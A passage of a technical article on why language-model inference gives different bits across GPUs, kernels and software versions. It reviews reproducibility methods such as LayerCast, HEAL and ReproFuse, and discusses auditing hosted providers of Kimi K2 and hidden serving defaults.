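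The software can also determine which circuit multiplies the numbers. The H100 has FP8 circuits that keep 13 places, but only one family of instructions uses them. If a kernel uses an older instruction, the GPU converts the FP8 inputs to FP16 and sends them to the 16-bit circuits, which keep 25 places. Two programs on the same H100 can therefore multiply the same FP8 numbers with very different precision.

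AMD's GPUs follow different rules. According to Xie and colleagues, the MI250X adds 16-bit products in small groups with ordinary FP32 additions. The newer MI300X aligns its products much as Nvidia's GPUs do, but it adds the running total in a separate step and rounds down there, which increases the magnitude of negative numbers instead of reducing it.

Differences between tensor cores can't explain all the distances in Cankaya's table. Khattak and Mikaitis found that the tensor cores in the A100, L40S and A2 handle 16-bit inputs identically, and the A2 belongs to the same subgroup of Nvidia's GPUs as the A40. Yet the A100, A40 and L40S all gave different results in FP16. The remaining differences probably come mostly from the choice of kernels, and perhaps from the circuits for functions such as the exponential.

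### Exponentials and square roots

Attention uses exponentials, and RMSNorm divides by a square root. GPUs compute these with *special function units*, circuits that approximate the answer from built-in tables, which differ between GPU generations. IEEE 754 requires correct rounding for basic operations such as addition and multiplication, but it lets designers approximate exponentials. Cankaya tested the instructions for exponentials, reciprocals and reciprocal square roots. Each always gave the same answer for the same input, but that answer could be up to two FP32 steps from the correctly rounded one.

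Many models use sines and cosines to encode the position of each token. Software libraries compute these values, and different libraries, or different versions of one library, give slightly different results for some inputs.

The compiler can also change the rounding by merging a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. With three significant digits, 1.11 × 1.11 − 1.23 is 0 if the computer rounds the product to 1.23 before subtracting, but 0.0021 if it rounds only at the end. Cankaya found that the compiler had done this in FlashAttention-2, merging two operations that the programmers had written in separate functions.

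### FP32 that is really TF32

Repeating a suspicious comparison in FP32 does not reliably test for rounding if the software substitutes *TF32*, which has the range of FP32 but only 10 mantissa bits, as many as FP16.

The A100 and later Nvidia GPUs have tensor cores that do TF32 arithmetic much faster than ordinary FP32 arithmetic. The program still stores its numbers as FP32, so the change isn't visible in the format of its inputs or outputs. The documentation of PyTorch, the library many serving programs use for their calculations, warns that in this mode multiplying a matrix by the identity matrix may change it, when it should stay the same. An entry of 1.0004, for example, comes back as 1, because the next TF32 number above 1 is about 1.00098.

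By default, current versions of PyTorch use TF32 for convolutions but not for matrix multiplications. An older copy of PyTorch's *numerical accuracy* page lists TF32 as the default for both. The same program can therefore multiply matrices in FP32 with one release and in TF32 with another. Setting the environment variable NVIDIA_TF32_OVERRIDE to 0 stops Nvidia's libraries from using TF32, even if the program enables it.

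Newer versions of cuBLAS have another substitute for FP32. According to Nvidia's *cuBLAS* (2026), the library can split each FP32 number into three BF16 numbers, multiply all nine combinations on the tensor cores, and add the results. This is at least as accurate as FP32, but the resulting bits may differ from FP32's. It works on some GPUs of the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. An operator can switch it on with an environment variable, without changing the program.

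### How libraries and autotuners choose kernels

Nvidia promises that cuBLAS gives bitwise identical results on every run if the CUDA toolkit version, GPU architecture and number of GPU cores are the same. It doesn't promise this across toolkit versions. The promise also doesn't apply when a program sends work to the GPU through several queues at once, because cuBLAS may then use different kernels depending on how much scratch memory is free. Programmers can prevent this by giving each queue its own scratch memory.

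cuBLAS is closed software, and it chooses a kernel for each matrix shape by rules that Nvidia doesn't disclose. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in these choices and had to record them shape by shape. The choice can matter a good deal. On an L40 with 256 tokens, Cankaya compared cuBLAS with CUTLASS, Nvidia's open library, in one feed-forward block (the part of a layer that follows attention). About 42% of the block's output values differed, typically by one or two rounding steps. On an A100 with 8,000 tokens, none did.

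A CUDA update can change results on the same GPU, though not every update does. Cankaya compared A100s running CUDA 12.8 and 12.9, and every hidden state matched in all 29 layers sampled. Nvidia's notes for that update list no changes to the A100's kernels. Between CUDA 11.8 and 12.1, however, the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B differed by 1% to 5% of their size, and the difference grew from layer to layer. For comparison, rounding a single number to BF16 changes it by at most about 0.4%. Cankaya attributes the difference to cuBLAS 12.0, which added kernels and changed how the library selects them.

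The driver, the software that connects the operating system to the GPU, can have a similar effect. Some programs ship without finished machine code for a particular GPU, so the driver produces it when the program starts. As Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, a driver update can therefore change a program's output bits even if nobody has edited the program.

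An autotuner keeps whichever version of a kernel runs fastest on the local GPU, so it may select different versions on two machines. Cooper and colleagues' search selected different versions when repeated on one machine. cuBLAS also has an experimental autotuning setting.

Switching between versions of the same kernel changes the results for some kernels but not others. In Yang and colleagues' tests, 6,304 versions of one matrix multiplication all gave the same bits, but 2,720 versions of an attention kernel gave 266 different results, and four versions of a split-K multiplication gave four different results. So when an autotuner picks the fastest version of the attention kernel, its choice also determines how the output is rounded.

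### What fixes the bits of a matrix multiplication

Yang and colleagues explain why most settings of a matrix multiplication have no effect on its result. The tile size doesn't change the order of addition within any one output value, as long as the kernel uses the same tensor-core instruction. Loading data earlier or later has no effect on that order either. The settings that do affect the result are:

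- how many products one instruction adds to the running total
- whether the instruction's result joins the running total with one rounding or two
- whether a leftover group of products comes first or last, when the length of the sum isn't a multiple of the group size
- where the kernel cuts the sum into parts, and in what order it adds the subtotals
- which number formats it uses for the subtotals and for their total

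Yang and colleagues collect these settings in a short record. To find the record for cuBLAS, whose code they couldn't read, they used sums made almost entirely of zeros. In one test with 576 terms, they put a tiny number, $2^{-15}$, at position 0, and the pair 1024 and −1024 at two neighbouring positions further along. If all three numbers are in the same part of the sum, adding 1024 rounds the tiny number away, so the total is 0. If the pair is in a later part, it cancels there and the total is $2^{-15}$.

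They then moved the pair along the sum one position at a time. The total stayed at 0 until the pair reached positions 192 and 193, when it first included the tiny number. The tiny number was lost again when the pair reached positions 383 and 384. A boundary there put the two large numbers in different subtotals, and the tiny number was lost to rounding when the kernel added it to the 1024. The kernel was therefore summing the terms in three parts of 192 each.

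Yang and colleagues repeated such tests for three recent Nvidia GPUs and two generations of cuBLAS, then wrote their own kernels to match cuBLAS. On the GB300, they compared their kernels with cuBLAS on 110,813 random FP16 matrix shapes, with ten sets of inputs for each. The results were bit-identical for all but 60 shapes, for which cuBLAS gave incorrect results.

The error shows that a library version can change more than rounding. For a sum of 8,648 products, one version of cuBLAS on the GB300 added only the first 8,640, so it returned 8,640 when every input was 1. An older version handled the same sum correctly but dropped terms from sums of other lengths. PyTorch's standard matrix multiplication doesn't use the faulty method, so few language models are likely to have been affected.

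Yang and colleagues also built a checker that determines whether two compiled kernels will always give the same bits. It reads the assembly code, the last readable form before machine code, and works out which numbers each kernel adds and in what order. If the two orders match for every output value, it certifies the kernels as equivalent. They ran it on 51,152 compiled versions of Nvidia kernels, and every certified pair gave identical results on the GPU.

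Two kernels may be equivalent even if the checker doesn't certify them as a pair. For the attention kernel, the checker sorted the 2,720 versions into 2,655 groups, ten times the true number. An autotuner can use the checker to search only among versions certified as equivalent to a chosen kernel, but it will skip some that are also equivalent.

The checker can't determine whether two generations of GPU will produce the same bits. It assumes that a tensor core adds 16-bit products exactly and rounds once, but Xie and colleagues and Khattak and Mikaitis found that the core cuts off bits first. The wrong assumption makes no difference when both kernels send the same products through the same circuits in the same order. But the A100 and H100 have different circuits, so matching records would not guarantee matching bits. Yang and colleagues did not test their records across different machines.

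### Dividing a model among GPUs

A model that is too large for one GPU can run on several. In *pipeline parallelism*, each GPU holds some of the layers and passes its output to the next. This adds no arithmetic. Cankaya ran Mistral Small 3 this way on one, two and four A100s, and the results were bitwise identical.

*Tensor parallelism* splits the matrices within each layer. Some of the splits run through the middle of a sum, so each GPU computes a subtotal and the GPUs then add their subtotals together:

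$$y = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \left( \sum_{k \in K_g} x_k w_k \right)$$

Here $G$ is the number of GPUs and $K_g$ is the set of terms that GPU $g$ holds. If a sum has 4,096 terms, two GPUs produce two subtotals of 2,048 terms each, and four GPUs produce four subtotals of 1,024. With one GPU, there is no outer sum.

The GPUs often round their subtotals before exchanging them, to save time. Suppose they keep three significant digits and each quarter of the sum comes to 100.4. With four GPUs, each sends 100, and the total is 400. With two GPUs, each computes 200.8 and sends 201, and the total is 402.

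With more than two GPUs, the order in which they add the subtotals matters too. Four GPUs might compute $(a+b)+(c+d)$ or $((a+b)+c)+d$, depending on how the communication software routes the data. Splitting a matrix also gives each GPU a smaller matrix, and cuBLAS may choose a different kernel for it. Moving a model from two GPUs to four can therefore change its outputs, even if the type of GPU and the software stay the same.

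### Which differences are large

Cankaya roughly ranks the causes from the number format, the largest, down to batch size, with tensor parallelism among the smallest. To compare some of them, Cankaya recorded a result on one GPU and recomputed it on another, mostly going from an A100 to an H100, with one setting changed. The table shows the resulting difference as a multiple of the difference caused by changing the GPU alone.

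| Setting that changed | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| Method of compressing the weights to 4 bits (AWQ or GPTQ) | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Attention implementation | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 17 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Marlin kernel on or off | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| One, two or four GPUs per layer | 0.90 | not measured |

A value near 1 means the change of GPU hides the effect of the setting. If the outputs of two machines with different GPUs differ by ten times the usual amount, the cause is probably the number format or the attention implementation. If the difference is the usual size, you can't tell from the comparison whether batch size or tensor parallelism also changed. These figures come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the ratios may be different for much larger models.

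A weight hash would detect the difference in the first row, because the two compression methods store different numbers, but not the differences in the other rows.

### A checklist for two machines

The first step is to confirm that the weight hashes match and that each machine repeats its own results. The next is to compare the logits for the same saved token IDs. If the software gives access to the values inside the model, those values can be compared to find the first operation whose output differs. In Cankaya's test on the L40, the output of RMSNorm matched exactly but the outputs of the matrix multiplications right after it did not, which suggested that the choice of kernel caused the difference.

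Cankaya found that the effects of different causes roughly add up, so the distance between the logits should shrink as each one is removed. Change one thing at a time, in this order:

1. **Number format.** Compare the formats that the machines use for the loaded weights, the calculations and the KV cache. Turn off TF32 and FP32 emulation on both.
2. **Attention implementation.** Select the same one by name on both machines, because each may have a different default, and match its version.
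3. **GPU model.** Repeat the test on two GPUs of the same model if possible. The same generation isn't enough, as the A100 and A40 show. With FP8, also check which instructions the kernels use.
4. **Software versions.** Match the CUDA toolkit, cuBLAS, PyTorch and the serving program. The quickest way is to run a copy of one machine's software container on the other. The driver is usually outside the container, so compare it separately.
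5. **Kernel selection.** Copy the saved autotuning results and the compile cache if the GPUs are the same model, and give cuBLAS the same amount of scratch memory.
6. **Parallel layout.** Use the same number of GPUs per layer and the same method of adding their subtotals. The number of pipeline stages shouldn't matter.
7. **Batch and prompt processing.** Match the batch size and the points where the server divides the prompt, using the tests for a single server.

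On two GPUs of the same model, the distance should reach exactly zero, unless a kernel uses atomic additions. On different GPU models, it will usually stop above zero, even when every setting matches.

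## Getting identical results on different GPUs

Two methods deal with the differences that remain between GPU models. One is to compute so precisely that the differences hardly ever change a token. The other is to fix every operation and its order, so that different GPUs produce the same bits.

### LayerCast: store in BF16, compute in FP32

Running a model entirely in FP32 makes rounding differences much smaller, but the weights take twice as much memory as in BF16. LayerCast, which Yuan and colleagues released as a patch for vLLM, stores the weights of the matrix multiplications in BF16 and converts each matrix to FP32 just before using it. The conversion is exact because every BF16 number is also an FP32 number. All calculations run in FP32, and memory use is 34% lower than with everything in FP32.

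With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of problems diverged across different batch sizes and GPU configurations, compared with more than 90% in BF16. Even with everything running in FP32, 2.2% of problems still diverged.

The main drawback is slower inference. During generation, a GPU spends much of its time reading weights from memory. Cooper and colleagues point out that LayerCast writes its FP32 copy of each matrix to GPU memory and then reads it back for the multiplication, so storing the weights in BF16 does not reduce memory traffic. FP32 arithmetic also can't use the fast 16-bit tensor cores, which matters most when the server is busy. Yuan and colleagues put inference time with full FP32 at about twice that of BF16, but in later tests of LayerCast under heavy load, each output token took 4 to 13 times as long.

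### HEAL: add precision where rounding does the damage

Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) ran those tests in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* to find where extra precision matters most. They ran each type of kernel in FP32, in ordinary BF16, and in a mixed version that rounded the inputs and outputs to BF16 but did the arithmetic in FP32. For almost every type of kernel, the mixed version had nearly the same error as ordinary BF16, so most of the error arises when a kernel rounds its results to store them for the next kernel. Attention was the exception, because it also rounds values partway through its calculation.

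Their system, HEAL, increases precision in three places:

1. It keeps the values passed between layers in FP32, and it multiplies matrices in FP16 instead of BF16.
2. It stores attention's keys and values, and the queries that attention compares with the keys, as 16-bit integers with a shared scale.
3. It splits each input to a matrix multiplication into two FP16 numbers, so that tensor cores can process both parts.

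Integers suit the second step because FP16 uses five of its 16 bits for the exponent. If the largest value in a group is 8, the integer steps are about 0.00024 apart over the whole range, while FP16 numbers between 4 and 8 are 0.0039 apart. FP16 is finer only for values below about 0.25. The scales increase the size of the KV cache by only 1.6%.

The third step preserves precision that FP16 alone would lose. For example, FP16 rounds 1.00012 to 1. HEAL stores the 1 and, as a second number, the remainder of 0.00012 multiplied by 1,024, which is 0.12288. The tensor cores multiply the weights by each number, and HEAL divides the second result by 1,024 and adds it to the first.

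Zhu and colleagues tested five models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions, using an A100, an H100 and an AMD MI300X. They counted how often the final answer differed from the answer in an FP32 run on the H100.

| Arithmetic | Final answers that changed | Time per output token, relative to BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 11.47% | 1 |
| LayerCast with TF32 | 2.64% | 2.2 to 3.0 |
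| LayerCast with true FP32 | 0.03% | 4.2 to 13.1 |
| HEAL, first step only | 1.77% | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| HEAL, all three steps | 0.07% | 1.7 to 2.2 |

HEAL's 0.07% is about three questions in 4,500. On models with 4-bit weights, HEAL also reduced the share of changed answers from 4.4–14.5% to at most 0.39%. The TF32 result matters to anyone who uses LayerCast, because vLLM's Triton attention kernels use TF32 by default even when the rest of the model runs in FP32. Zhu and colleagues had to request standard FP32 arithmetic inside the attention kernel to get the 0.03%.

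These percentages count only final answers, so two runs that both choose option B may have generated different text before reaching it. HEAL doesn't guarantee identical bits, which Zhu and colleagues list as a limitation.

### Whether any level of precision is safe

Zhu and colleagues argue that identical bits are unnecessary, because answers rarely change once the error falls below a certain threshold. Cooper and colleagues found no such threshold when they measured the gap $g$ between the top two logits at 2.6 million positions. About 1% of the gaps were smaller than 0.1, and about one in 10,000 was smaller than 0.001. For small $x$,

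$$P(g \le x) \approx \rho x$$

with $\rho$ between 0.06 and 0.17, depending on the model. If a change of GPU typically moves the gap by $\delta$, the chance of a flip at any one token is roughly

$$q \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\,\delta$$

The half is there because only a change in one direction brings the two tokens' scores closer together. Making the arithmetic ten times as precise removes about nine in ten flips, but some will remain no matter how much the precision increases.

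In BF16, changing the GPU changed the gap by a median of 0.063. With $\rho = 0.1$, $q$ is about 0.003, so half of all outputs would diverge within about 220 tokens. With LayerCast, the median change between an A100 and an L40S was 0.000018. The same calculation gives less than one flip per million tokens, so about 0.9% of 10,000-token outputs would diverge. Cooper and colleagues' more careful version of this estimate was typically about 1.5 times the divergence they measured.

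HEAL's results also look more like a steady decline than a threshold. For Qwen3-8B, the typical error in the last hidden state was about 160 times smaller with HEAL than with BF16, and changed answers were about 160 times rarer. For the other four models, changed answers fell by a smaller factor than the error did. A changed-answer rate of 0.07% is low enough for most people who care only about the final answer. But a scheme that treats any difference between two outputs as proof of cheating would eventually accuse an honest provider, and adding precision cannot rule this out.

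### ReproFuse: fix every operation

Cooper and colleagues' ReproFuse stores weights in BF16 and computes in FP32, as LayerCast does. LayerCast leaves the matrix multiplications to cuBLAS, which may use a different kernel on each GPU. ReproFuse uses its own kernels, which follow four rules meant to keep the operations and their order the same on every GPU.

**Using only standard fused multiply-add** helps make results identical across GPUs. This instruction multiplies and adds with one rounding, and IEEE 754 specifies its result to the last bit. The GPU's ordinary cores follow the standard, unlike its tensor cores. When Cooper and colleagues allowed TF32 on the tensor cores, none of nine test multiplications gave the same bits across an A100, an L40S and an H100. Turning off TF32 in PyTorch had no effect on the test kernels, because they are written in Triton, where the programmer has to specify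 the arithmetic for each multiplication.

Autotuning can make results differ between GPUs. ReproFuse avoids this by picking kernel settings from the matrix shape alone. An autotuner run on each of the three GPUs picked the same settings on all three for only three of the nine shapes, and its choices led to different bits for two of the nine. For the eight shapes that come from real models, ReproFuse's fixed settings took 1.4% longer than the fastest settings at the median and 22% longer at worst.

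**One method is to split sums in fixed places and add the parts in a fixed order.** For one matrix shape, setting the number of splits by the number of cores gave 2 splits on the A100, 8 on the L40S and 16 on the H100. In ReproFuse, the number of splits depends only on the length of the sum, and a second kernel adds the subtotals in order. This was slightly faster than atomic additions, which for most shapes gave 50 different results in 50 runs.

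ReproFuse uses one set of fixed settings for batches of 1 to 64, so a request gets the same bits in any of them. At a batch size of 65, it switches to a second set, which it also uses for processing prompts, and the bits change.

To test the kernels, Cooper and colleagues ran seven matrix multiplications with identical inputs on the A100, L40S and H100. ReproFuse gave bitwise identical results on the three GPUs for all seven multiplications, while LayerCast's method did so for none. Some pairs of GPUs did match on some matrix shapes with LayerCast's method, probably because cuBLAS happened to choose the same kernel for both. Where the results from two GPUs didn't match, 88% to 99% of the output values differed, but by no more than five millionths of the output's scale.

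The researchers then ran three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, making twelve tests. In BF16, the text differed between at least two of the three GPUs on 31% to 100% of the problems, depending on the test. LayerCast's outputs diverged in five of the tests, on at most 0.51% of the problems. ReproFuse's outputs diverged on one problem, and all three GPUs still gave the same final answer to it.

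That problem arose because ReproFuse covers only the matrix multiplications by the model's weights. Attention, normalization and sampling still use vLLM's usual kernels, whose results can vary between GPUs. The inputs to attention in the first layer were identical on all three GPUs, but the H100's output differed by about 0.00000006. That difference spread through the later layers and produced an exact tie between two tokens on the H100.

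Such flips are rare, but the logits often differ. The gap between the top two log-probabilities was bitwise identical on the A100 and L40S at 98.4% of positions, but comparisons with the H100 matched at only 9.6%. An auditor comparing an A100 with an H100 would almost always find identical text but would usually find that the logits were not bitwise identical.

Yang and colleagues made a change to the Triton compiler that might help with normalization. Kernels now always add values in a balanced tree, whatever layout they use. On the GB300 and H100, 19 of 27 kernels ran within 10% of their usual speed. The change standardizes only the order of addition, so attention would still need an exponential function that gives the same bits on every GPU.

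Cooper and colleagues expect their rules to work on any chip that implements fused multiply-add correctly, but they tested only Nvidia chips. AMD's GPUs use different compilers and libraries, so correct arithmetic alone would not make their results match Nvidia's bit for bit.

ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. It converts the weights inside the multiplication kernel, so the GPU reads two bytes per weight instead of four. The largest gains were on the L40S, which does FP32 arithmetic quickly but has relatively slow memory. Without tensor cores, and for a batch of 32, the L40S was even faster than the more powerful H100 on four of the five matrix multiplications in a small Llama model.

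ReproFuse's gain over LayerCast was at most 43% on the A100 and H100. Zhu and colleagues found that LayerCast took at least five times as long per token as BF16 on those GPUs, so ReproFuse is probably still several times slower than BF16 on a busy server.

### Kernels that ignore the number of GPUs

Cooper and colleagues ran each model on one GPU. Larger models need tensor parallelism, where the number of GPUs affects the grouping of terms in each sum. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents kernels that keep the grouping the same when the number of GPUs changes.

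Only some of the matrix multiplications need them. Many splits give each GPU a set of complete sums, which don't depend on how many GPUs there are. Splits that cut through the sums occur at two points in each layer, at the end of attention and at the end of the feed-forward block. For those, Zhang and colleagues always add in the same tree. With eight blocks of terms, the order is

$$((b_1+b_2)+(b_3+b_4))+((b_5+b_6)+(b_7+b_8))$$

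One GPU can compute the whole expression. With two GPUs, each computes one half, and they add the two halves at the end. With four, each starts with one pair. All three cases involve the same additions. The tree requires that the number of GPUs be a power of two and that each GPU hold an equal share of the blocks.

Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics problems with one, two, four and eight GPUs and three batch sizes, using the same random seed throughout. Across these 12 configurations, BF16 gave 12 different outputs per problem on average. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average to 7.87, and adding the tree-based kernels reduced it to 1.

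The figure of 7.87 is high because the batch-invariant kernels kept outputs the same across batch sizes only on one or two GPUs. There was one output on one GPU, one on two GPUs, and three each on four and eight GPUs, for a total of eight. The kernels probably didn't work on four or eight GPUs because the order of addition can change with the batch when there are four or eight subtotals, but not when there are two.

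On four Nvidia H20 GPUs, generation with this method took 22% to 63% longer than with ordinary BF16, and batch invariance accounted for about half of the extra time. But the method lets a checker use fewer GPUs than the provider. Zhang and colleagues compared vLLM on four GPUs with training software that did not split the matrices, and every token probability matched bit for bit.

Zhang and colleagues tested the L40S and the RTX PRO 6000 separately and got identical outputs within each GPU type. The kernels still use tensor cores, so outputs may still differ between the two types. The serving program can also make outputs vary. When a 32-billion-parameter model nearly filled the memory of two L40S cards, the way vLLM split up prompts changed the outputs, and the researchers had to process one request at a time.

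### Exact sums and integer arithmetic

If a computer keeps every digit until the end of a sum, any order of addition gives the same total. *Rethinking floating point for deep learning* (2018) describes the Kulisch accumulator, which does this with a register wide enough to hold both the largest and the smallest possible product of two inputs. The accumulator adds all the products exactly and rounds once, at the end.

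The required register width depends on the number format. Products of two FP16 numbers range from $2^{-48}$ to almost $2^{32}$, so the register needs 80 bits, plus a few for the sign and for carrying. BF16 has a much larger range and needs 522 bits. For the 64-bit numbers common in scientific computing, Yang and colleagues give a width of 4,288 bits.

The Ozaki scheme computes exact sums with circuits that GPUs already have. It splits each input into 8-bit integers, which the GPU can multiply and add without rounding. According to Yang and colleagues, both methods take several times as much computation as ordinary arithmetic. They make only the sums exact, so different GPUs can still give different results for exponentials and square roots.

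*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) describes tritify, a program that runs models without floating-point numbers. It converts the weights to integers once, with about 19 bits of precision. While the model runs, it looks up exponentials in a precomputed table and calculates inverse square roots with integer arithmetic. Some steps still round, but always by the same rule, and the sums are exact.

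Karim ran a 512-token input through Qwen2.5-0.5B on an Apple laptop chip and an AMD server CPU, which use different instruction sets, and got logits with the same SHA-256 hash. Karim also split GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 107 billion parameters, among three machines and got the same hashes as on one machine. There is much less evidence for GPUs. Karim compared a GPU with a CPU on only one matrix multiplication, and the results matched.

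Tritify is slow and needs a lot of memory. Even with its fastest settings, it took 11.4 seconds on the 512-token input with a model of only half a billion parameters. GLM-4.5-Air's integer weights take up 427 GB, or four bytes per parameter, twice as much as BF16.

The converted model is also slightly different from the original. On the 512-token input, its top token matched a floating-point version's at 509 positions. Two people who want to compare outputs should therefore hash the converted integers, since a hash of the original file doesn't show how each of them converted it.

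### One GPU model and one software image

All these methods allow the hardware to vary, but they are slower or don't cover everything. The simple alternative is for both parties to use the same GPU model and the same software image, a packaged copy of the serving program and its libraries. This removes most of the causes of variation that Cankaya identified, because both machines then run the same kernels.

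The parties still have to match what is outside the image, such as the driver and the number of GPUs. They also have to either match the batches or use a batch-invariant mode. PyTorch's deterministic mode has similar conditions and covers only runs on the same release and platform.

This approach needs no special kernels and covers attention, normalization and sampling as well as matrix multiplication. It lets the GPU use its tensor cores at full speed and works with compressed weights, as long as the kernels are run-to-run deterministic.

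The drawback is that both parties need the same hardware. Zhu and colleagues note that data centres often mix GPU generations and manufacturers, so a provider may not be able to run all requests on the same GPU model. An auditor may also have trouble renting that GPU years later. The provider has to keep the old image for as long as anyone may want to reproduce its outputs.

Using one GPU model and one software image is still the best way to get identical bits from a large model. The tree-based kernels also help if the two parties have different numbers of GPUs. If the GPU models differ and only the final answer matters, HEAL is more practical because it is much faster than FP32 and has also been tested on AMD hardware. ReproFuse suits people who need the same text on different Nvidia GPUs and can accept slower generation and an occasional mismatch.

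| Method | Guarantee | Coverage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCast | None, but differences are very small | Whole model; tested on Nvidia and AMD | 4.2 to 13.1 times BF16's time per token under heavy load |
| HEAL | None; 0.07% of final answers changed in tests | Whole model; tested on A100, H100 and MI300X | 1.7 to 2.2 times BF16's time per token |
| ReproFuse | Identical bits from multiplications by the weights | A100, L40S and H100; not attention, normalization or sampling | Slower than BF16, but 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast |
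| Tree-based kernels | Identical bits on 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs | Whole model, on one GPU type at a time | 22% to 63% more time than BF16 |
| Exact accumulation | The same sum in any order | Sums only | Several times the work |
| Integer arithmetic (tritify) | Identical bits wherever the program runs | Whole models on two types of processor; one multiplication on a GPU | Four bytes per weight, slow, and a converted model |
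| One GPU model and one image | Identical bits, if the kernels are deterministic and the batch handling and layout match | Every operation in the image | No slowdown from the image itself; both parties need the same GPU model |

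## Comparing providers that serve the same model

Most people who use a large open model send requests to a company that hosts it, and they can't match that company's GPUs or read its settings. Two companies can serve a model from the same weight files and still return outputs that differ by far more than rounding would explain. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from vLLM, describes a test that sent about 4,000 requests to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 running on vLLM. The model produced 218 valid *tool calls* (structured commands to other software), while Moonshot's own service had produced 1,286.

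A gap like this can come from rounding, a mistake, or a deliberate choice such as compressing the weights to save memory. Customers need to know which, because a provider should disclose its choices and fix its mistakes, while rounding differences are mostly unavoidable.

### What a provider chooses

| Choice | Example | Hash of the original weight files |
|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed in advance | A 4-bit version of the model | No longer matches |
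| Weights compressed while loading | vLLM started with an FP8 option | Matches |
| KV cache precision | FP8 instead of BF16 | Matches |
| Attention backend | FlashAttention-3 or Triton | Matches |
| Chat template | An older system prompt | Matches, unless the hash also covers the template |
| Default sampling settings | A penalty on repeated words | Matches |
| Tool-call parsing | A strict or a tolerant parser | Matches |

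The second row is the easiest to overlook. *DiFR* ran ordinary Llama 3.1 8B in vLLM with one argument changed. With `quantization` set to `fp8` or `bitsandbytes`, vLLM converts the weights to 8 or 4 bits as it loads them. The hash of the files stays the same, as it does with a switch between BF16 and FP16, but converting to FP8 can change a weight by about 6%, far more than rounding to BF16 does. vLLM can also store the KV cache in FP8, which is set through a separate argument, `kv_cache_dtype`.

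The `bitsandbytes` option didn't work for Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the researchers used a copy that Red Hat had already compressed to 4 bits. That copy has a different hash from the original. An auditor who checks only the files would notice this compression but not the compression that `bitsandbytes` does at startup.

### The Kimi K2 comparisons

In 2025 Moonshot published a test for companies that host Kimi K2. It sends the model 4,000 requests that offer tools, then counts how often the model calls a tool, how often it stops without calling one, and how many calls have an invalid format. A similarity score measures how close these counts are to those from Moonshot's own service. SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a summary of the project, lists scores of 99.3% for Moonshot's faster Turbo service, 92.9% for Novita, 89.4% for Groq, 88.8% for Fireworks, 70.5% for Nebius, 49.1% for Chutes and 48.9%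 for AtlasCloud.

Random sampling can't explain the largest gaps. The official service made valid tool calls on about 32% of requests. If two identical services each answered 4,000 requests at that rate, their totals would typically differ by about 40 or less. The totals for Moonshot's two services differed by 15, while the first vLLM run's total was more than 1,000 below the official service's.

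The cause of that shortfall was mostly text handling, and the engineer found three faults:

- A prompt for Kimi K2 should end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. As a security measure, vLLM passes a chat template only the arguments that its function lists by name, and the argument for this marker wasn't listed. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation in plain text instead of calling a tool.
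- vLLM turned empty messages into a small data structure, and the template printed that structure into the prompt as text.
- The parser expected call IDs such as `functions.search:2`. When the model wrote `search:2`, the parser failed and discarded the whole call.

After Moonshot corrected the template, 1,007 of the 1,325 tool calls that the model attempted on vLLM were valid. Many of the invalid calls named tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which blocks tokens that would lead to an unavailable tool. The service also rewrites old call IDs before the model reads them. Its perfect record therefore depends on this added software as well as the weights, and a host that runs the weights correctly can still have a lower success rate.

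Two services can also make similar numbers of calls but on different requests. The vLLM server attempted 1,325 calls, close to the official service's 1,286, but a request-by-request comparison gave a precision of 82% and a recall of 85%. These percentages imply that the vLLM server made about 240 calls where the official service made none, and missed about 190 that the official service made. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.84. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version of the test for the EvalScope evaluation program, a score of about 0.73 counts as a pass.

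Moonshot later added Kimi K2 Thinking to the comparison, and in 2026 it released a broader tool with Kimi K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many of the strange benchmark scores users reported came from wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. Moonshot also found other widespread differences between hosts.

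The new tool first checks that a host enforces such settings, then runs tests aimed at particular faults. One test uses competition mathematics problems, which require very long answers and can expose cache errors and quantization damage that short tests miss. The official service scores 98.4% on this test. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so it suits a hosting company better than an ordinary customer.

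### Hidden defaults and the 16.6-point gap

The 16.6-point swing between serving programs comes from Pape, Evertz and Schönherr's *The Silent Hyperparameter*. They compared five programs with Hugging Face's transformers library, using five models, four benchmarks and one type of GPU. All runs used greedy decoding, FP16 weights and one request at a time.

The largest gap was for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B on school mathematics problems. Transformers, llama.cpp, SGLang and vLLM all scored between 78.2% and 78.5%. LMDeploy scored 73.5% and Ollama 61.9%.

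Most of that gap came from prompt formatting and default settings, not rounding. Ollama and LMDeploy each added a start-of-text marker to an already formatted prompt. Removing the marker raised Ollama's score by 7.4 points and LMDeploy's by 4.7, which brought LMDeploy level with llama.cpp and SGLang. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1 by default. Such a penalty usually divides the positive logits of tokens that have already appeared, so a logit of 20 falls to about 18.2, a drop of more than 14 BF16 steps. This affects the numbers and symbols that a calculation has to repeat. Switching the penalty off raised Ollama's score by 11.7 points. Ollama's two gains add up to more than the original gap, so their effects must overlap.

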